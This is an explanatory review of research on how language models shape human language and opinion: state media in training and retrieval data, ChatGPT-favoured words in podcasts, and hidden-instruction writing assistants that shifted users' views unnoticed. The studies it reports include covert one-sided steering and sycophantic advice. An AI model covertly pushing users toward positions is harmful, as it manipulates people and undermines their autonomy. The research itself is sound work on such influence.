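For American models, mirroring might also explain the gap, since a question in simplified Chinese suggests that the user is from mainland China. Waight and colleagues' comparison of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language, makes mirroring less likely to be the whole explanation. Where the press was less free, models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Where it was freest, the answers differed little, and those in the local language were sometimes slightly less favourable. If mirroring were the only cause, the local-language answers should have been more favourable in the freer countries too.

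The 2026 rerun found a very strong correlation (−0.89) between press freedom and favourable local-language answers, but countries with a restricted press also differ from others in wealth, the amount of text they put online and the opinions people feel safe expressing. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* adds that a model's region of origin affects its training data, languages and moderation all at once, which makes the causes hard to separate from outside.

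### Crimea "rejoined" Russia, or Russia "annexed" it

The Russian and Ukrainian governments back different terms for what happened to Crimea, which Russia has controlled since 2014 and Ukraine claims as its own territory. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected state media articles from open web datasets used to train models. In English, Russian state media wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia "annexed" it. "Rejoined" suggests that Crimea returned to where it belonged, and "annexed" suggests that Russia took another country's land.

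The Russian term has more exposure in this material. Li and colleagues analysed 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the factual statements the researchers extracted. But state media from all countries made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of pages in the English web data, and models also learn from private newspapers and reference works. The Russian term's lead in state media therefore does not mean it is more common in training data as a whole.

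State media can also reach a chatbot after training, through search. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Li and colleagues asked four models, in the languages of the countries concerned, which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. When the system retrieved articles only from the state media of the country whose language the question used, the answers moved towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest with English-language articles, which governments mostly aim at foreign readers.

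Retrieving articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but the answers agreed less with Wikipedia, the researchers' standard of accuracy. The models were fairly old, from the GPT-4o generation, and Li and colleagues have not yet repeated the test on newer ones.

Like POLI-SHIFT, their experiment recorded positions, not words, so it is unclear whether the models also copied "rejoined" or "annexed" from the articles in the prompt. A company could quickly end this kind of influence by removing an outlet from its search results, but phrases from training data remain until it retrains or replaces the model.

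### Whether states do this on purpose

Governments write rules for developers to change what models produce, but their influence on training text may be a side effect. Roberts told UC San Diego that the findings are not evidence that governments control their media "with chatbots in mind". However, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, who writes that state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. The two statements are compatible because Roberts is describing long-established media systems, while Sadeghi is describing a newer tactic.

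A government's share of a model's training text can also grow when other publishers withhold their pages, even if its own outlets publish nothing more. Li and colleagues found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English web data in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came about because editorially independent public broadcasters increasingly blocked the programs that collect web pages.

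### From the model's words to the public's

All of these results concern what models write. Waight and colleagues did not test whether people who read a chatbot's answers began to say "people's democracy", and Li and colleagues did not test whether people began to say "rejoined" or "annexed". This research therefore provides no evidence that state influence on models has changed the public's words.

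It would be difficult to show that a language model taught someone in mainland China an official phrase, because they could have learned it from a newspaper, a study session or the party's app. Scripted articles grew from about 5% of party newspapers' front pages in the early 2010s to 20% by 2022, according to earlier research that yaqil cites. Chinese speakers elsewhere would be a better group to study because they come across these phrases less often. In Waight and colleagues' training experiment, the effect also carried over most strongly from simplified to traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan.

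In October 2023, Taiwan's national academy, Academia Sinica, released a research model partly based on one from mainland China. Within days, as yaqil recounts, users noticed that it gave October 1, the mainland's holiday, as National Day and named Xi Jinping as "our country's leader". Those mistakes were obvious to Taiwanese users, but an official phrase in an otherwise accurate summary would be much easier to overlook.

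## ChatGPT's favourite words in unscripted podcasts

Language models would have their most durable effect on political vocabulary if people kept using the models' wording in conversation, without a model supplying it. The best evidence that this can happen concerns words with no political meaning, such as "delve". *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured whether ChatGPT's favourite words became more common in podcasts. The much larger version of July 2026 also includes an experiment in which people picked up a chatbot's words within minutes.

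The researchers chose speech because a word can spread in writing without anyone learning it. Someone who pastes a paragraph from ChatGPT into an email may send "delve" to a hundred colleagues and never say it, just as newspapers printed the AP's wording without adopting it in their own articles. Scripted speeches, including many in parliaments, raise the same problem. In unscripted conversation, speakers have to come up with the words themselves.

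### Scoring the words that ChatGPT prefers

To find ChatGPT's favourite words, the researchers took about 18,000 abstracts of scientific papers and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo polish, improve or clarify them. They then checked which words appeared in more edited abstracts than originals.

Each word's score is a log-odds ratio. Suppose a word appears in 1 of 99 original abstracts and in 19 of the 99 edited copies. The researchers add 1 to each count and to the total so that a count of zero does not break the calculation, which makes the shares 2/100 and 20/100. The odds are the share of texts with the word divided by the share without it, so they rise from 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02, to 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The new odds are about 12 times as high, and the word's score is the natural logarithm of 12, or about 2.5. A score of zero means that editing did not change how many texts contained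 the word, and a negative score means that the models tended to remove it.

"Delve" scored above 4, so its odds of appearing were more than 50 times higher after editing. "Boast" and "meticulous" scored above 2.5. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models and instructions people used most, so the researchers recalculated the scores for 1,000 random mixtures and used each word's median score.

An edited abstract has the same subject as its original, so a high score reflects word choice rather than topic. Rozado's comparison of chatbots with members of Congress could not separate the two. The same calculation on drafts about taxation would show how often a model replaces "death tax" with "estate tax". However, Yakura and colleagues did not study contested terms, and none of the 36 highest-scoring words in their podcast analysis is contested.

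### Finding conversations without a script

The podcasts came from a public catalogue of English-language series, with episodes from January 2017 to April 2026. The initial sample contained 1.4 million episodes about science and technology, education, business, sports and a mix of other subjects. Software kept only episodes whose middle ten minutes had at least two speakers taking turns, which removed monologues and news bulletins.

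Two people can also read a script together, so the researchers added a second filter. Three listeners rated 399 episodes by how often the speakers hesitated, corrected themselves or said things like "um", and a classifier learned to predict these ratings from the audio with about 90% accuracy. The two filters left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk.

The researchers transcribed everything with one speech-recognition model because a change of software can look like a change in language. In YouTube's own transcripts, for example, "um" became unnaturally common from May 2020, probably because YouTube had started using a system that wrote it down. The researchers also used a language model to exclude irrelevant meanings, such as Taylor Swift and the SWIFT banking network from the count for "swift".

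### Estimating use without ChatGPT

Yakura and colleagues then had to estimate how common "delve" would have become without ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Djourelova could compare places that relied more and less on the AP, but ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once. They therefore compared words instead of places, using synthetic control, a method that combines several unaffected cases to estimate what would have happened to the affected one.

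For "delve", the researchers began with words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since a speaker who picks up "delve" may say "explore" less. From the rest, they selected the 100 words whose use had risen and fallen most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release. A program then weighted these words so that their average use followed that of "delve" as closely as possible over those six years. The largest weights went to "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). The researchers used the same weights to estimate how common "delve" would have been after the release date without ChatGPT.

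As a simplified example, suppose there are only two comparison words. Before ChatGPT's release, one appears in 2% of episodes, the other in 4%, and "delve" in 3%. Weighting the two comparison words equally matches the 3% for "delve" exactly. If they later appear in 2.2% and 4.2% of episodes, the estimate for "delve" without ChatGPT is 3.2%. If "delve" actually appears in 4.6%, its frequency is 44% above the estimate.

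Such a gap could also arise by chance, so the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words as if ChatGPT had favoured that word. For every word, they divided the size of the errors after the release by their size before it. "Delve" had the highest ratio of the 101 words in science and technology podcasts, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The gap also appeared with four other ways of choosing or weighting the words, or counting their uses, though the statistical support was weaker in three.

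### How much more often people said the words

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its estimated level without ChatGPT, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
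| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

Only science and technology podcasts show a clear rise in ChatGPT's favourite words. The result for business podcasts is borderline, and the result for the general sample, which is closest to everyday public speech, is compatible with no change. The rise in science and technology was about as large without the ten shows that used "delve" most, so it did not come from a few heavy users.

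Other words that ChatGPT favours also became more common in these podcasts. Of the 36 words in the top 1% by score, 28 rose relative to their synthetic controls and 8 fell. Thirteen of the rises and 2 of the falls were statistically clear. On average, the words' growth sped up enough to add about 11% to their use after 18 months, so "delve" was an extreme case. Words that ChatGPT tends to remove did not become rarer. Yakura and colleagues also tested 28 earlier months as assumed release dates and found no comparable acceleration at any of them.

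A slow trend that began before ChatGPT is therefore an unlikely explanation, but something else that changed at about the same time could still be responsible. AI came up much more often in science podcasts after November 2022, and words such as "GPU" and "Python" also became more common. The podcasts' guests may have changed as well.

Scripted episodes that passed the filters are another possible source of error. If a tenth of the remaining episodes were scripted, and "delve" became slightly more than five times as common in those alone, its overall frequency would rise by 44% without any change in spontaneous speech. The true share of scripted episodes is unknown. A fivefold rise across them would require many podcasters to have adopted AI-written scripts by early 2024, so scripted episodes could explain some of the effect but are unlikely to explain all of it.

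### A smaller study with synonyms for comparison

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared word use before and after 2022 in 22.1 million words from 17 popular science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from each show for the two periods. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to language models, 20 appeared in the podcasts. These 20 became about 23% more common on a weighted average.

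Anderson and colleagues also counted 87 synonyms of words on the list, including "explore" and "examine" for "delve". Use of the synonyms rose by only 3% on average, within the range of chance, with 42 rising and 45 falling. If speakers had been discussing the same ideas more often, the synonyms should have risen too. A general move towards formal speech is harder to rule out, because the listed words all belong to a formal or academic register and many of the synonyms are ordinary words.

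The results for single words are much less reliable. "Delve" became 47% more common, close to Yakura and colleagues' estimate, but the increase, from about 31 uses to 50, was not statistically significant and amounted to only about one extra "delve" in every 44 episodes. "Crucial" became 25% less common, although it rose in the larger study.

Some of these differences may come from the mix of speakers. The numbers of episodes were equal, but the amounts of talk were not, and the share of all words from Lex Fridman's long interviews grew from 21% to 31%.

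Anderson and colleagues do not conclude that language models caused the rise. Many of the words were already spreading before ChatGPT, so the models may have amplified a trend that people started. One of the clearest increases, for "align", may reflect more discussion of aligning AI with human values. Anderson and colleagues argue that stronger evidence would require following individual speakers for years and recording how much AI text they encounter. Yakura and colleagues use synthetic controls to account for earlier trends, but their podcast data do not show whether the people who said "delve" had ever used ChatGPT.

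*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports a similar contrast in written news, where words overused by GPT-4.1 became more common while matched comparison words did not. But reporters can use a model to write, so this is weaker evidence that people have learned the words.

### Why "delve" became less common again

Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then declined. One reason Yakura and colleagues suggest is that people began to avoid the word after the news and social media made it famous as a sign of AI writing, since using it could make a speaker seem inauthentic or less competent.

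The other reason is that OpenAI's models stopped adding "delve" to text. When GPT-3.5 Turbo edited arXiv abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word rose about 380-fold. They rose about 100-fold with GPT-4 Turbo and 40-fold with GPT-4o. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reduced the odds to about 0.7 times their original level.

The timing suggests that "delve" declined partly because people avoided it. In mid-2024, free users were switching to GPT-4o, which still heavily overused the word. Scientists were also using it less before GPT-5 existed. Anderson and colleagues found that its frequency in abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, fell from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025.

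"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which were never as notorious as "delve", remained more common in science and technology podcasts even though GPT-5 no longer overuses most of ChatGPT's typical words. This is further evidence that speakers were avoiding the more notorious words. However, the three words may also have become habits that no longer depended on the models, or people may have continued to encounter them in text from other companies' chatbots.

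The decline in "delve" is more certain than its fall below the level expected without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, the confidence intervals for the two periods do not overlap, so use of the word clearly declined. But the later interval includes zero, meaning no difference from the expected level, in every category except the general sample, where the result is borderline. The largest shortfall was in sports podcasts, where "delve" had never risen. By 2026, the comparison words may no longer have been a good guide to the expected level, because the researchers had chosen them for how they behaved before November 2022.

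### Learning "mug" from a chatbot

The podcasts can't show how an individual picks up a word, so Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw six pictures and questioned a chatbot based on GPT-4o to find out which one it had been given. After choosing a picture and learning the right answer, they described it aloud.

The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup", "repair" and "fix", or "glossy" and "shiny". They randomly assigned each participant to a version of the chatbot. If a participant asked about a "cup", a chatbot instructed to use "mug" would say "mug" in its answer.

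During the game, participants used a given word in 61% of their descriptions if the chatbot had used it, compared with 17% if the chatbot had used the other word in the pair. After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They still used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it earlier, compared with 23% if the chatbot had used its synonym.

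In a final task, participants saw single images and picked the word they preferred. They chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. A word's share was therefore 63% if the chatbot had used it and 37% if it had used the alternative, a gap of 26 points compared with about 36 in the descriptions. The descriptions were meant for a future player of the same game, so some participants may have treated the chatbot's words as part of the game. The gap was smaller in the final task but did not disappear, which suggests that this explains only part of the chatbot's influence on the descriptions.

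Only 15 participants (3%) mentioned the pattern when asked whether anything about the chatbot's language had stood out. Evidently, they could pick up a word without admiring it or deciding to copy it.

Yakura and colleagues call the result entrenchment, or lasting uptake. The experiment shows that people can keep using a chatbot's word after a short interruption and apply it to new pictures, but not how long the habit lasts. Most participants probably heard "cup" many times in the following week, which may have restored their earlier habit. The decline of "delve" shows that even a change across many speakers can be temporary.

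The chatbot's instructions also told it never to repeat a participant's synonym, whereas real chatbots adapt much more to their users' wording. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed 5,000 English conversations with versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each of 100 common nouns, she took the share of replies containing the noun when the previous message had used it, and subtracted the share of all replies containing it. If a noun appears in 5% of a user's replies overall but in 19% of those that follow ChatGPT's use of it, its score is 0.14.

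That is the average score for users, and it is similar to the 0.10 to 0.13 Blevins found in conversations between people. ChatGPT's average was 0.44, about three times as high. Both scores include repetition that comes from staying on one topic, so they overstate how much each side copies the other's choice of synonyms. But the difference implies that a user's word will often replace the model's before the model's word can spread much. A user is most likely to learn a term from the model when they have not yet named the thing themselves.

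### Whether people would pick up contested terms

The researchers chose word pairs that don't differ strongly in formality or signal loyalty to a group. A person who normally says "cup" loses nothing by saying "mug". But PsyPost notes that many Republicans call the events at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 a "protest", while many Democrats prefer "insurrection" or "riot". Somebody who switches from one side's word to the other's may seem to have changed sides and, as Walker and colleagues' results suggest, may lose the trust of allies. People therefore have a reason to notice such a word in a chatbot's answer and refuse to repeat it.

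No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving people a chatbot that uses contested terms and recording what they say afterwards. The nearest evidence is an experiment on sentence structure with human speakers. In *Socially-mediated syntactic alignment* (2014), Kodi Weatherholtz and colleagues had participants listen to a political tirade and then describe unrelated cartoons. In an example from the University of Rochester's *Thinking alike changes the conversation*, some people heard "Congress is giving too much money to welfare moochers", and others heard "Congress is giving welfare moochers too much money". The first group was more likely to say a waitress was "giving a banana to the monk" than "giving the monk a banana".

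Participants who disagreed with the speaker copied the structure less, or not at all, but there was still some copying across the whole sample, whatever people thought of the speaker. The researchers concluded that imitation is partly automatic, and that it is stronger when people feel similar to the speaker or prefer to compromise in a conflict.

Resistance to a model's contested terms could be stronger or weaker than in the experiment. Few people notice the order of "banana" and "monk", but "death tax" is an obvious political signal, which should make it easier to reject. But the speaker in the experiment delivered an openly political message, and users have less reason to see a chatbot as an opponent when it uses a contested term while helping with a tax form.

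Resistance should also vary by word. People can link some everyday words to a party, but *Can we detect conditioned variation in political speech?* reports that in some tests their judgements only weakly matched the parties' real usage. A mildly partisan word could therefore spread much as "showcase" did, because few listeners would associate it with the other side. People with little interest in politics may not recognise even the famous pairs.

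If people resist only the other side's terms, a model that uses the same terms with everyone would influence some people more than others. Suppose it always writes "estate tax". Democrats and people with no fixed preference might say "estate tax" more often, while committed Republicans kept saying "death tax". The public would then use the model's term more overall, but the two parties' vocabularies would become more polarised.

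Yakura and colleagues' simulation of how a word could spread leaves out this kind of resistance. In it, 2,000 speakers each choose between two synonyms and occasionally copy a random contact. Adding a source that never changes its word and talks to up to 10% of the speakers, as a chatbot might, makes that word more common even among speakers who have no direct contact with it. An ordinary speaker who never changes their word has much less influence. But every simulated speaker is as willing to copy one contact as another. Among real people with mostly like-minded friends, a contested term might spread quickly on one side but not to the other.

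Podcasts would be a poor place to look for ChatGPT's effect on contested terms, even with synthetic controls. "Pandemic" and "vaccine" became rarer after ChatGPT's release for unrelated reasons, and the frequency of terms for immigrants or taxes can change just as sharply with an election campaign or a new bill. A synthetic control built from words like "arc" and "dose" would not predict those changes. Models may also use different terms depending on the user's wording, so it would be unclear which term most people had encountered.

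Anderson and colleagues worry that political and social beliefs could "seep in" from models as words do. Their data contain no evidence on this, and a person can adopt a word without changing their opinion. Experiments with writing assistants test more directly whether opinions change.

A modified version of the picture game could test contested terms. The chatbot would discuss short news items instead of pictures, and would be randomly assigned to say "estate tax" or "death tax". Researchers would record participants' party and usual term beforehand, then ask them to talk about the tax a week later in a different setting. The test would need to include both people who already use the term and people who rarely hear it, to separate the effect of party from that of novelty.

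## Writing assistants that suggest one side's arguments

A writing assistant uses a language model to suggest, complete or rewrite a user's text. Email autocomplete is a simple example. If its suggestions favour one side of a debate, they could change both the text a person sends and what the person believes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave people an assistant secretly set to argue for one side and found that it affected their views. Other researchers have since found similar effects on issues such as the death penalty. The assistants in these experiments suggested whole arguments, so the results are stronger evidence about persuasion than about which of two names people choose for the same thing.

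### Writing about social media with a biased assistant

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 US adults to answer the question "Is social media good for society?" in at least five sentences, on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion. They chose a politically relevant question on which few people have entrenched views. A randomly chosen third of the participants wrote without an assistant. Another third used an assistant that favoured social media, and the rest used one that criticised it.

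The assistant ran on GPT-3. When a writer stopped typing, a suggestion appeared in grey after the cursor about a second and a half later. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or carry on typing. Before sending the unfinished text to the model, the software added a hidden instruction to explain why social media was good, or why it was bad. With this instruction alone, the model began to agree with writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Of the complete sentences the model then suggested, 86% supported the intended side. Without the second instruction, the assistant would have partly mirrored its users, much as the chatbots in POLI-SHIFT did.

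Five hundred other people then labelled the sentences in the posts. Participants who wrote alone argued that social media was bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Compared with them, participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad. "Twice as likely" comes from a logistic regression, which compares odds, so for the favourable assistant it probably means a rise from 28% to about 44% of sentences rather than 56%.

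Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. The assistant had the most effect on people who took less than 160 seconds, but those who spent four to six minutes still shifted by about half as much. Most participants also did much of the writing themselves. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant moved the average answer by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved it by 0.19 in the other direction. Because the two assistants moved opinion in opposite directions, using an assistant cannot by itself explain the result. The opinions expressed in the posts moved by about 0.5 standard deviations, so the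 assistants changed what people wrote more than what they said they believed.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, because people might then have felt committed to their answers. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, but without earlier answers the researchers could not tell which individuals had changed their minds. They asked participants afterwards what they had thought before the task, but the assistant seems to have influenced these recollections too.

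Few people noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Only 10% of those whose view it supported disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed.

### Standardised tests, the death penalty and fracking

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including four of the five researchers from the 2023 study, turned to more political topics in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. They preregistered both, meaning they recorded their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later.

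*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing and received no suggestions. Everyone then answered questions about testing and, to disguise the study's purpose, about several unrelated topics.

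People who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who had written alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions. These users selected themselves, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing whole groups. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them. Those who accepted none therefore probably included many opponents of testing, which should have made a shift in favour of testing harder to find.

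The fixed list had a weaker effect than the assistant, so reading the arguments seems to be only part of the explanation. The rest is less clear. Users of the assistant received repeated suggestions, mid-thought and fitted to their own sentences, while the other group saw the list once before starting. In the preprint, Williams-Ceci and colleagues attributed part of the assistant's influence to people putting biased viewpoints into their own writing. In the published abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, they concluded only that the suggestions did more than make the biased information come to mind more easily.

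For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, took a liberal position on some topics and a conservative one on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment.

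People who used the assistant moved from their earlier opinion towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not. This is a harder test than the one on social media because many Americans have long-standing views on the death penalty. But the overall result also includes less familiar topics, such as genetically modified organisms, on which people may be easier to persuade.

About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The phrase combines two judgements, so some people may have agreed because the arguments seemed reasonable, even if they noticed that all of them favoured one side. The denials are harder to dismiss, because the same people's answers had shifted.

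Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that a widely used biased model could decide an election, since "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". But the experiments measured opinions on issues, not votes. Djourelova studied what happened after the AP stopped using "illegal immigrant" and found a change in some policy views but none in voting.

### Warnings and debriefings

Because most people in the first experiment had missed the bias, Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that pointing it out would make people harder to influence. Similar warnings had helped people resist misinformation. So in the second experiment, they told some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and others right after it.

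Neither group shifted less than people who received no such information. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the researchers were "very surprised" that the early warning failed. It gave people a chance to be on guard throughout the task. The later debriefing could have helped by prompting people to correct their opinions before reporting them. But people who do not feel influenced have no reason to make a correction and no way of knowing how large it should be.

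The warnings may still have caused a modest reduction, which an experiment with 1,097 people in at least four groups could easily have missed. But the result is more convincing because different kinds of warning also failed in other experiments.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that gave overly agreeable advice. The more detailed labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but none of the labels made them less susceptible to its advice. The researchers suggest that labels affect people's deliberate judgement of a chatbot, while agreeable advice may work through feelings, such as the sense of being understood. This explanation fits a flattering chatbot better than an autocomplete tool, which does less to make people feel understood.

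Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested warnings using ordinary models with no added bias. They asked 669 people to write paragraphs giving their opinion, showed them an AI-written version, and told them to edit it until it matched what they thought. Some first had to acknowledge a notice about the effects of AI on writing, such as its tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. In an earlier study, most writers had disliked the idea of this happening to their own text. But the notices did not reliably make people edit the AI's version more often (the rate without a notice was 23%), and did not make them less likely to prefer it to their own.

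Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to each biased suggestion. Interviews with users of a similar assistant suggest why a general warning may not help much while they are writing.

### How a suggestion enters a writer's thinking

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues had 19 people write about social media with a one-sided assistant like the one from 2023. Immediately after each session, the researchers replayed it on a screen, showing every keystroke and suggestion, and asked the person what they had been thinking at particular moments.

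People usually began with ideas of their own, such as friends they had made online during the pandemic. When they paused to compose the next sentence, a suggestion appeared and took over their attention because it was right where they were about to type. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The same person typed fast to avoid the pauses that triggered suggestions.

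Writers tended to decide whether to keep a suggested sentence by asking whether they agreed with it, or at least whether it contradicted anything they had planned to write. They rarely asked whether it was the point they most wanted to make. Approving a finished sentence is quicker than thinking of one, and many participants admired how well the model wrote. One participant had intended to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

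Finally, writers edited the suggestions they accepted, usually keeping the underlying idea. They shortened the text, changed "however" to "but", or added an example from their own lives. Someone who accepted a sentence about connecting people across the world might go on to describe a friend abroad. Even a rejected suggestion could set the subject of the next sentence, as when one participant wrote a counterargument to a favourable claim about social media. Writers felt in control throughout because they could delete anything they disliked.

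One reason warnings about bad suggestions fail may be that a suggestion about online harassment, for example, is reasonable by itself. The bias comes from the arguments the assistant leaves out, and a writer who checks one sentence at a time will not see those.

The accounts come from only 19 people, all recruited through one online platform, and people who watch a replay may invent reasons for things they did without much thought. Bhat and colleagues therefore also examined 1,291 of the writing sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than those who wrote alone. Reading and judging suggestions evidently took up much of the time they saved on typing.

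The researchers used language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' sentences into 20 topics, such as loneliness, addiction and staying in touch with friends. If a participant had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that they wrote about it were 3.97 times as high. When the researchers counted only words that participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. For example, if 20% of people would write about loneliness without seeing a suggestion about it, seeing one would raise that to about 50%. With the same 20% baseline, the figure for self-typed text would rise to about 29%.

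Neither number measures how much the suggestions changed what people wrote. The model based its suggestions on what a person had already typed, so someone who began by writing about loneliness was more likely to receive a suggestion about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues therefore describe their work as "not strictly causal". The differences between the groups are better evidence, because Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone, so an assistant can make its users' writing less varied while also pushing them towards one side.

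Writers altered the model's words more readily than its ideas, so an assistant might change a person's arguments without changing their political vocabulary. For example, a person might accept an assistant's argument against a tax and then replace the assistant's name for the tax with their own. But writers mostly edited for style and to sound like themselves, so somebody with no preferred name for the tax would have little reason to change the assistant's.

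### Why writing might change an opinion

None of these studies establishes why participants' opinions changed as well as their writing. Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, because a mismatch feels uncomfortable. They may infer what they believe from their own essay, particularly if they had no firm view before. Or the suggestions may leave one side's arguments fresh in their minds when the survey begins.

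Fresh memories would explain why the views of people who accepted no suggestions still shifted, but not why the assistant had a stronger effect than a list of the same arguments. The idea that people adjust their views to fit what they have written explains the stronger effect, but it seems to require that they first write something biased. People who accepted no suggestions may still have written something biased, since Bhat and colleagues found that suggestions also influence the sentences people type themselves. Several of these processes could operate together.

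Gradual persuasion by good arguments looks less likely to be the main cause. In the 2023 experiment, the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence onwards. If the arguments had slowly persuaded people, their posts should have leaned further as they wrote.

Participants probably didn't produce much of the shift by guessing what the researchers wanted and answering accordingly. Only about 14% of those in the 2023 experiment suspected that it was about the assistant's effect on their opinions.

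### Search summaries and conversations

One-sided AI text can influence people who only read it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Some pages also had a summary of about 100 words, written by GPT-4o to stress either the benefits or the harms.

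The summaries moved attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale in the intended direction, towards benefits or harms. This is about a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to the effect on opinions about social media. The summaries contained only information found in the search results below them, so the effect came from selecting and condensing that information. Summaries of harms also changed people's intended behavior and policy support, but summaries of benefits had no statistically significant effect on either.

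Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes somewhat more than those in the middle. But the participants could not click on any results and had not chosen the question themselves. Someone with a real question about raw milk might read further and come across opposing arguments. Health topics are also less tied to party loyalty than taxes or immigration.

A conversation experiment in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* is more informative about ordinary chatbots because it compared deliberate bias with the models' own leanings. Its 1,523 participants said whether they were for or against proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For most proposals, they first had a three-minute conversation with a chatbot. The researchers had already measured many models' positions and picked the most liberal and most conservative ones for each topic. They instructed some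 of these models to argue their side and others only to stay on topic.

Models instructed to argue for one side moved people's answers towards that side by 10.6 percentage points more than models without the instruction. The models that behaved as usual had no detectable effect (an estimated −0.2 points), and the margin of error was small enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's answers moved less when a model argued against their own party.

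This result is the best evidence that a model's political lean need not influence the people who talk to it. One possible explanation is that the participants never encountered the lean, since a model that gives liberal answers in a survey may still discuss gun control even-handedly. Another is that they did encounter it, but three minutes of mild bias made no difference. Either way, the result concerns conversations, where the model's words stay separate from the user's. A writing assistant puts its words into the user's text, and the comparison with the fixed list suggests that this makes it more influential.

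### From built-in bias to everyday assistants

Jakesch and colleagues gave their assistant a strong bias to find out whether such a tool could change opinions at all. Their results, and those of Williams-Ceci and colleagues, show what a company or government could do deliberately. Hidden instructions are easy to add, users rarely notice the bias, and general warnings seem to offer little protection. The results do not show how much an assistant changes opinions when nobody has told it what to argue.

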